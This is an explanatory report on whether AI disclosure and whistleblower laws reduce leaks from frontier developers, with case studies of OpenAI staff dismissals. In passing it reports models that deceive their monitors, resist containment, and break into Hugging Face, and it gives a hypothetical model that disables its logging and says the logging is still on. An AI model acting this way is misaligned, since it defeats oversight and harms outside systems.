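# Do legal disclosure duties reduce leaks from frontier AI companies?

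## What is a legal disclosure channel, and how does it differ from a leak?

A legal disclosure channel is a route that a statute creates or protects for information about an organisation to reach people who would not otherwise have it. AI regulation uses two kinds. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information or report it to a public authority. A whistleblower channel lets an individual report a concern, either inside the company or to an authority. The report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. A leak is an insider's unauthorised release of confidential information to anyone outside the company, whatever the motive.

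California enacted both kinds of channel in September 2025 through SB 53, and New York and Illinois have similar laws, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The legislature's findings, at the start of the law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), list public trust, accountability and prompt warning of risks among the reasons for the law. They do not mention leaks, so any reduction in leaks would be a by-product.

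### What insiders know

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold, and SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Disputes over leaks most often involve OpenAI and Anthropic.

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can learn a good deal about it from customer complaints, researchers' tests, news coverage and competitors' analysis. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only by a company's own staff provides none of this information. Such a model may also be riskier, because companies often use internal versions without the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests, and may let them read private code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably tell which internal models exist,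 what they can do or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that developers could answer about the models they use internally, such as how long a model works without a human steering it, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model consistently fool its monitors. An employee on the right team may already know the answers. In a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies argued that employees are often the only people with access to a company's internal practices, as summarised in Tech Policy Press'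 *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers*.

In November 2026, for example, more than two dozen sources told the Axios reporter Madison Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources also said that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of the models gave their monitors a false account of their reasoning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources are unnamed, so readers cannot check them. They also disagreed about whether the problem can be fixed, so their inside knowledge does not settle that question.

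Another case is an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers investigated by reading the agents' written reasoning, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could examine the logs only because OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry.

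The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), scored 14 developers on their openness to the public. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the developers did to reduce them. These scores predate SB 53 and are based on reports the developers submitted. Access has widened somewhat since then. In the autumn of 2026, the Journal reported that Anthropic would give METR staff "employee-like access", though the designs of its models stayed off limits. But companies grant this kind of access voluntarily and can narrow it again.

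### Four ways for information to get out

A fictional case helps show how the routes differ. Suppose a large frontier developer plans to launch a model in two weeks. Its test team puts the model in a sealed practice network and checks whether it will switch off the software that logs its actions. In 6 of 50 runs, the model switches the software off and then reports that it is still on. Managers add a safeguard and order a shorter retest. The model passes, and they keep the launch date. One engineer on the team thinks the retest was too easy. The rules discussed below are California's actual rules.

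The company may publish the finding, and by launch day it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If this test was part of those assessments, readers, including competitors, would probably learn that an early version interfered with its logging in some runs and that the company added a safeguard. The summary could omit the 6-in-50 figure, the length of the retest and the engineer's doubts, because the company doesn't have to publish the full assessments and may redact trade secrets and security details. If the company cancelled the launch, it would not have to publish this summary.

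The company may report confidentially to an authority. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so a few officials could learn of the problem even if the model never went on sale. The failed safety test would not by itself be a critical safety incident, the class of serious event that SB 53 requires developers to report. The definition covers some deception by a model against its developer, but not deception during a test meant to provoke it. The threshold for real events is also high, and CalMatters reported that advocates want it lowered to cover incidents like the recent hackings.

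The engineer could use a protected channel to complain to a manager with authority over her, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. She could include the raw result and her reasons for distrusting the retest. The recipient would then know much more than a reader of the company's summary, but the public would learn nothing new. The law protects her only if she belongs to the group of staff it covers and has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the disclosure law. A failed test might not justify either belief, but a published claim that the model had passed every test might well justify the second.

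The engineer may instead leak the test log to a reporter. Within days, the public, the company's competitors and anyone who wants to misuse the model can read about the 6 in 50 result. An editor may hold back dangerous details, but the company gets no chance to redact them. The reporter may lack the context to judge whether the retest was adequate. SB 53 does not name journalists among the people a covered employee may tell, so the engineer could not rely on its protection here.

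The same fact can travel by all four routes. A disclosure is a leak if the information was confidential and nobody with the authority to release it had agreed, so speaking out is not always leaking. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. A person can give such a warning as an opinion, without releasing any confidential record. A concern can also move from one route to another over time. OpenAI staff raised worries about lax security with the company's leaders and board, beginning before the end of 2022, and in 2026 people familiar with those complaints described them to the press, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

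### The closest precedents

Disclosure laws for AI are too new to have a track record, so most of the evidence has to come from older laws with a similar design. The closest match for a disclosure duty is freedom-of-information (FOI) law, which lets anyone request records held by public bodies. The body must either release the records or cite an exemption, such as national security or personal privacy. As with a disclosure duty, the obligation falls on the organisation, even if it would rather stay silent, and no employee has to take a personal risk. However, FOI requesters choose their own questions, whereas lawmakers set the questions for a disclosure duty in advance and may not think of the one that troubles the staff.

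FOI laws also bind only public bodies. They cover a private developer's records only if the developer has given them to government, and California has largely exempted those too. Under SB 53, incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and covered employees' reports are all exempt from the state's public-records law. The legislature's stated reason was that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A journalist who requested the invented company's risk summary would therefore not receive it.

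Whistleblower laws are the precedent for disclosure by individuals. They forbid employers to retaliate against people who report wrongdoing, usually on two conditions described by Bommasani and colleagues: the report concerns a topic the law covers, and the person follows the prescribed procedure. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, value these laws partly because they give government access to vital information about risks. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covered federal employees. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty other statutes in which Congress has since included similar protections, some of which extend to private firms. Whistleblower law is therefore a closer analogy for AI companies than FOI is, though still an imperfect one.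 Bommasani and colleagues note that private employees generally have weaker protection than public ones, and that many statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct. Those statutes may not protect an employee who reports that a company is ignoring its own safety policy, since doing so may be legal.

### The claim and its rival

This report tests the claim that staff have less reason to leak when their company has a legal duty to disclose. An engineer who knows about a failed test has less reason to go to a reporter if the result will appear in a public summary, or if she can safely take it to someone with the power to act. The rival claim is that disclosure duties give staff more to expose. Charnock and colleagues observe that disclosures create a record against which outsiders can check a company's later conduct. This is a benefit, as they say, but it also makes an internal document more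 newsworthy if it contradicts the record. SB 53 strengthens this effect because it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Under the first claim a legal channel is a substitute for leaks, and under the second it is a complement, meaning that it prompts or supports them. Both claims could be true for different people and different secrets, in which case the net effect is what matters.

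### Why leaks are hard to count

Testing either claim directly would require counting leaks before and after a law took effect, but only leaks that someone discovers or publishes can be counted. The visible number is the true number of leaks multiplied by the share that comes to light, and a new law or security policy can change both. In a hypothetical case, a whistleblower channel cuts leaks from 20 a year to 16, while a stricter security team raises the share that comes to light from 25% to 50%. The visible total rises from 5 to 8 even though leaking has fallen by a fifth.

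What counts as one leak is unclear. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for a single article, which could count as one leak or more than two dozen. Some of those sources were outside the companies and may not have broken any duty of confidence.

The dispute at OpenAI shows that a published story may not be enough to establish who leaked information, or whether anyone did. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". The company opened a leak investigation and later fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for violating what it called "clear policies for handling sensitive information". All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.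 Korbak says the company told him that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels, while he was assigned to work with outside investigators. A researcher compiling a dataset would have to decide whether to count this as one leak with an unknown source, several breaches of policy, or no leak by any of the three.

Leaks are also hard to count usefully because people leak for different reasons. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV reported that, according to a court filing, the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the charge is true and recordings reached anyone outside the company, this was a leak by the definition above. But a safety-reporting channel would not have served the same purpose, so a total that combines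 such cases with leaks motivated by safety concerns will tend to understate any effect the channels have.

A fall in visible leaks is just as ambiguous, since either fear or a good alternative can cause it. Korbak said after the firings that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. If he is right, that fear would reduce both leaks and protected reports. The use of protected channels is also mostly hidden. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information each year about covered employees' reports. Those figures will show how many people used the channel, but not how many of them would otherwise have gone to a reporter.

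## Why do people inside AI companies leak or speak out?

Leaks are hard to count, but individual cases give some idea of why insiders speak out. For each case, it helps to ask what the person wanted known, whom they wanted to reach, what lawful route they had, and whether a disclosure duty would have removed the motive. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it could not have influenced the cases from 2024. The sample is also skewed, because almost every named case comes from OpenAI and unidentified leakers usually leave no account of their motives.

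### The 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, declined to sign. He had resigned that April because he no longer trusted the company to handle very powerful AI responsibly. He estimated that the equity he risked losing made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former staff from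 the promise.

Kokotajlo wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI in public. A duty to publish model risks would not have helped him, because it would not have covered an employment contract. Anyone who thought the contracts were illegal could complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had done so, alleging that the company's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from taking concerns to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports. The complaint reached the press even though the whistleblowers had used an official channel.

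Non-disparagement agreements may encourage leaks. They cover opinions and public facts as well as secrets, so a former employee who criticises the company under her own name could lose a lot of money. If she calls a reporter anonymously instead, she risks that money only if someone traces the call to her.

### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. Six withheld their names, according to The Verge, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement clauses, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, let staff raise them in public, and not punish those who did.

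They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection did little for them because it focuses on illegal conduct, and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks they feared. They also complained that companies knew a great deal about the capabilities and dangers of their systems but had only weak obligations to share it with governments, a problem that a disclosure duty directly addresses.

The letter's signatories also accepted that staff should first raise concerns through an anonymous process, once there was an adequate one that reached the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. Until then, they wanted to be free to go to the public. Of all the cases here, this most clearly supports the idea that reporting channels can substitute for leaks. But it is only a statement of intent, from people who wrote an open letter and leaked nothing in it. Their condition is also demanding.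 SB 53 gives covered employees a route to California's Attorney General, but it does not name an independent expert body.

Going public did get lawmakers' attention. Two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman citing The New York Times' report on the insiders' warnings. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to provide whistleblower channels and forbid retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

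### The April 2024 dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into alleged leaks. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what information the company thought they had leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the team responsible for controlling future systems smarter than people, and Izmailov had spent time on it. Too little is on record about Izmailov's case to judge whether he leaked or, if he did, why.

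In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had angered managers by sending the board a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his claim that the leak consisted only of sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He said OpenAI also objected to his telling a think tank and a friend that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would probably become a government project. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays his claim that such conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

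If Aschenbrenner is right, his trouble began when he used an internal channel, sending the board a memo about weak security. He could already reach the board, and a public summary of the kind SB 53 requires would have added little because companies may redact security details from it. A ban on retaliation would have helped him more. If OpenAI is right, he broke a confidentiality rule, and the memo is irrelevant.

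### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after months of disagreement over how the company should design its models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety staff read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this view into a model's decisions. Wang was a co-author.

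By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer while writing less down, according to The Wall Street Journal. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

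Korbak dealt with outsiders because he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

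OpenAI opened its leak investigation after The Information published an article about Astra on 1 September. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three employees into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

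OpenAI says it fired the three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. People familiar with the matter told the Journal, which first reported the dismissals on 1 October, that OpenAI had accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. A company spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams.

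On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders issued a longer statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had discussed in public. They denied that safety concerns or speaking out played any part, and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They added that the company generally keeps employment matters private. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the firings.

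OpenAI's position is broadly understandable. If staff talk to outsiders on an unapproved app that deletes its messages, the company cannot check what they shared, even if all of it was harmless. Like OpenAI, Anthropic guards its model designs, and it withholds them from METR because it considers the risk of a leak high.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being The Information's source and said the article had damaged their own effort to get companies to agree on limits. They said that contact with outsiders was part of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. According to the letter, Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

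The reasons they report hearing from OpenAI differ. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She also says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to.

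Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months about the loss of monitoring. Balesni wrote that the three researchers had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He later sounded less certain, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation".

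Nobody has publicly established who spoke to The Information, or whether the three passed confidential material to anyone unauthorized to receive it. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information, which is a different charge from leaking to the press. The disappearing messages might have settled part of the question either way.

The evidence on retaliation is also mixed. All three researchers had publicly expressed alarm about AI before OpenAI fired them, and the company has published nothing that would let outsiders check its reasons. But it had tolerated a good deal of open criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but accepts that OpenAI could have legal and practical reasons for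 not explaining itself. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a company can enforce an unclear rule more strictly against its critics.

### What would have changed the outcome?

Balesni wanted other companies to join a commitment, and Korbak wanted METR to see enough to do its job. They already had access to senior people at OpenAI and used it. A report to the Attorney General would have served neither aim well. SB 53 would not have protected their conversations with Greenblatt or METR, because it does not list outside evaluators among the people a covered employee may tell. A published risk summary would not have removed their motive, since their work depended on continuing discussion with outsiders. The three asked OpenAI for written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

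The source of the Astra article may have had a different motive. SB 53 was already in force, and OpenAI was about to release the model. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's own documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor. If OpenAI published that documentation with the model, a source who only wanted the public to know this could have waited a few days. But an insider might not know in advance what the company will publish. And a source who wanted to expose the technique itself could not have relied on a mandatory report, because companies may redact trade secrets.

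On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The internal channel did carry the warning to people with the power to act, but they did not act on it, and the warning later appeared in the press. It is unclear from this account whether the two employees themselves told the newspaper.

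On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that Balesni had helped to found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report any refusal to confirm. Staff who share Korbak's and Balesni's concerns can therefore raise them with approved outsiders, though OpenAI keeps some control over whether the public hears what they say.

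### Anonymous accounts in the press

Some insiders speak to reporters anonymously. An OpenAI staffer told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to a September 2026 letter in which Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment (Blumenthal, 2026). The staffer seems to have wanted the public to know that the Hugging Face incident was not the first of its kind. A duty to publish incidents promptly might well have removed that motive. But the state does not publish the incident reports it receives under SB 53, so even full compliance with that law would not have informed the public.

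Sources for the Axios report of 24 November 2026 told Mills about models they said were hard to contain. They also described arguments inside Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Employees at several companies said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

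In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that withholding a model from the public was not enough to make it safe, that Anthropic might accept moving more slowly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson denied that the companies have models they are struggling to make safe.

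State officials may already have known some of this from the developers' confidential risk summaries. Such a summary would probably not record an employee's view that executives care too much about profit, and because it is confidential, it could not start a public debate about whether to stop training. Casar said in response to the article that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

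Some of these conversations may not have been leaks. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned publicly about the pace of development, so some sources may have spoken with their employers' knowledge. Mills does not say whether any did.

### How far do staff trust internal channels?

The cases offer only indirect evidence of why employees leak or speak out. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition to slow down frontier development. Wang put the total at 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Many employees were therefore willing to criticize the industry's pace under their own names, but signing a petition reveals no secrets, and signers may still distrust their company's reporting line.

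After the October firings, Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. She and Korbak have direct knowledge of the company, but they are parties to the dispute. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's remaining staff had not commented on the firings. Fear, loyalty, legal advice or a belief that the company was right could explain that silence. To separate these explanations, a survey would need a random sample of staff and a guarantee that employers could not see individual answers. It would also need to ask people where they would take a specific concern, since answers to general questions about trust may not predict what they would do.

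### Which motives could a channel divert?

The table sorts the motives by whether a lawful channel could satisfy them. These judgements are inferences from the cases above, and one person may have several motives.

| Motive | Example | Could a lawful channel divert it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm about risk | The Right to Warn signatories; the sources for the Axios report | Often, if the recipient can act and the person learns what happened. Much less if the aim is to persuade the public or change the law. |
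| Reports of illegality | The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements | Yes, more than for any other motive, because an authority can investigate. The complaint may still reach the press. |
| Internal policy disputes | Balesni's campaign against designs that hide a model's reasoning | Partly. Approved contact with independent evaluators would help, but an authority usually cannot overrule a lawful business decision. |
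| Personal grievance | No clear example among these cases | Rarely. A safety channel does not settle disputes over pay, promotion or treatment, though an employment complaint might. |
| Gain | The OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recorder, if the charge is true | No. The information is valuable to the buyer because it is secret, and reporting a risk earns the seller nothing. |

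## What must AI companies disclose by law, and who gets to see it?

Legal disclosure can replace a leak only if the people an insider wants to reach learn the fact that worries her. California's SB 53 and similar rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union require companies to publish some information and send other information to officials in confidence. Officials receive the reports of incidents and of risks from unreleased models, the subjects that anonymous sources raised with Time and Axios.

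### What California makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

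The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Each must publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. It must also cover how the company stops insiders and outsiders from stealing unreleased models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

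California lets each company decide how to answer the questions its framework must cover. A developer could set a high threshold for danger and still comply, as long as it published the threshold. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer must also publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. An employee who notices managers skipping a review that the framework promises has therefore seen the company break state law.

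Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report is little more than a product description, covering the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can include all this in its system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a major model.

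A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, not while it keeps the model internal or shares it with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or test it. A substantially modified model counts as a new one, but each large developer defines in its own framework how much modification is enough. If a company redacts trade secrets or security details from a report, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself.

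### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the state. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
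- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A theft of weights that injures nobody does not qualify, however capable the model is. The natural reading also excludes an attack by a company's agents that costs another business $20 million, because that harm is far below the catastrophic threshold. Only the item on deception covers a warning sign before any harm occurs. Even then, the company has to judge whether the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and honest engineers could disagree about that.

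A company that reads the definition of an incident narrowly could therefore report nothing and believe it had complied. In a November 2026 report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues say that one of California's remaining tasks is to get enough information about serious incidents to government. The law provides for a yearly review, starting by 1 January 2027, of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. The review does not include the definition of an incident.

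### What only officials see

Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report to the Office only has to include the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to it later but does not have to. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large ones.

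Large developers also send the Office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless a company chooses another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the state's main regular source of information about unreleased models. SB 53 gives the Office no express power to demand the full assessment or the test results behind it, so officials depend on what the company includes in the summary. Only Office staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

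The public cannot request these documents, because SB 53 exempts them, like covered employees' reports, from the Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law. The exemption does not stop a company from publishing its own incident report. The Attorney General and the Office may also share incident and employee reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

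From January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The information must be anonymised and aggregated, as in the Attorney General's report on covered employees' reports. SB 53 does not itself require publication of either report, but it does not list them among the documents exempt from public records requests, so a request might succeed.

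These reports will give the public a count of incidents and perhaps a breakdown by type. They probably cannot include much more, because California has so few frontier developers. If the Office reviewed only three incidents in a year, even a one-line description of an unusual failure could identify the company. The Office would have to leave out the details that someone worried about a particular incident would want the public to know.

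### New York, Illinois and the European Union

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the California, New York and Illinois laws nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. New York and Illinois both adopted California's narrow four-part definition of a critical safety incident. The European rules are structured differently from the state laws.

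| Law | What the company reports | To whom | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if life is in danger | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent; summaries every three months by default | Safety framework; a report at each release. Annual anonymised figures go to the legislature and governor from 2027. |
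| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if life is in danger | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent; summaries every three months by default; ownership statement every two years | Safety framework; a report at each release. Annual anonymised figures go to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028. |
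| Illinois, SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | The same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The state emergency agency; incidents and audits also go to the Attorney General | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent; summaries every three months by default; audit report within 30 days of receiving it | A report at each release; from 2028, the safety framework and a redacted audit. Annual anonymised figures go to the legislature and governor from 2029. |
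| EU AI Act, as applied by its code of practice | A report on each model; serious incidents; technical documents on request | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Model report before release; incidents within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, even if its investigation is unfinished. A company needs the new office's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries less often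 than every three months, whereas in California it only has to tell the state.

New York also exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its FOI law. But according to the *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* alert, the new office can make rules requiring companies to report or publish more, including information after a critical safety incident. New York could therefore tell the public more about incidents than California does, without passing another law. It is not known whether it will, since the Act has not taken effect.

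Illinois is the first of the three states to require an outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read unredacted versions of the company's published documents and must describe any material failure to follow the rules. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The company then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

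The auditor's report could be the most useful of the published documents for an insider who believes that managers are ignoring the safety framework, because someone other than the company writes it. But the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, so a company could pass with a weak framework that it followed fully.

The European Union's AI Act sets disclosure duties, which companies can meet by following a code of practice. They can also show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could begin enforcing them only on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a report on each model's characteristics, risks and safeguards before putting the model on the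 market (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

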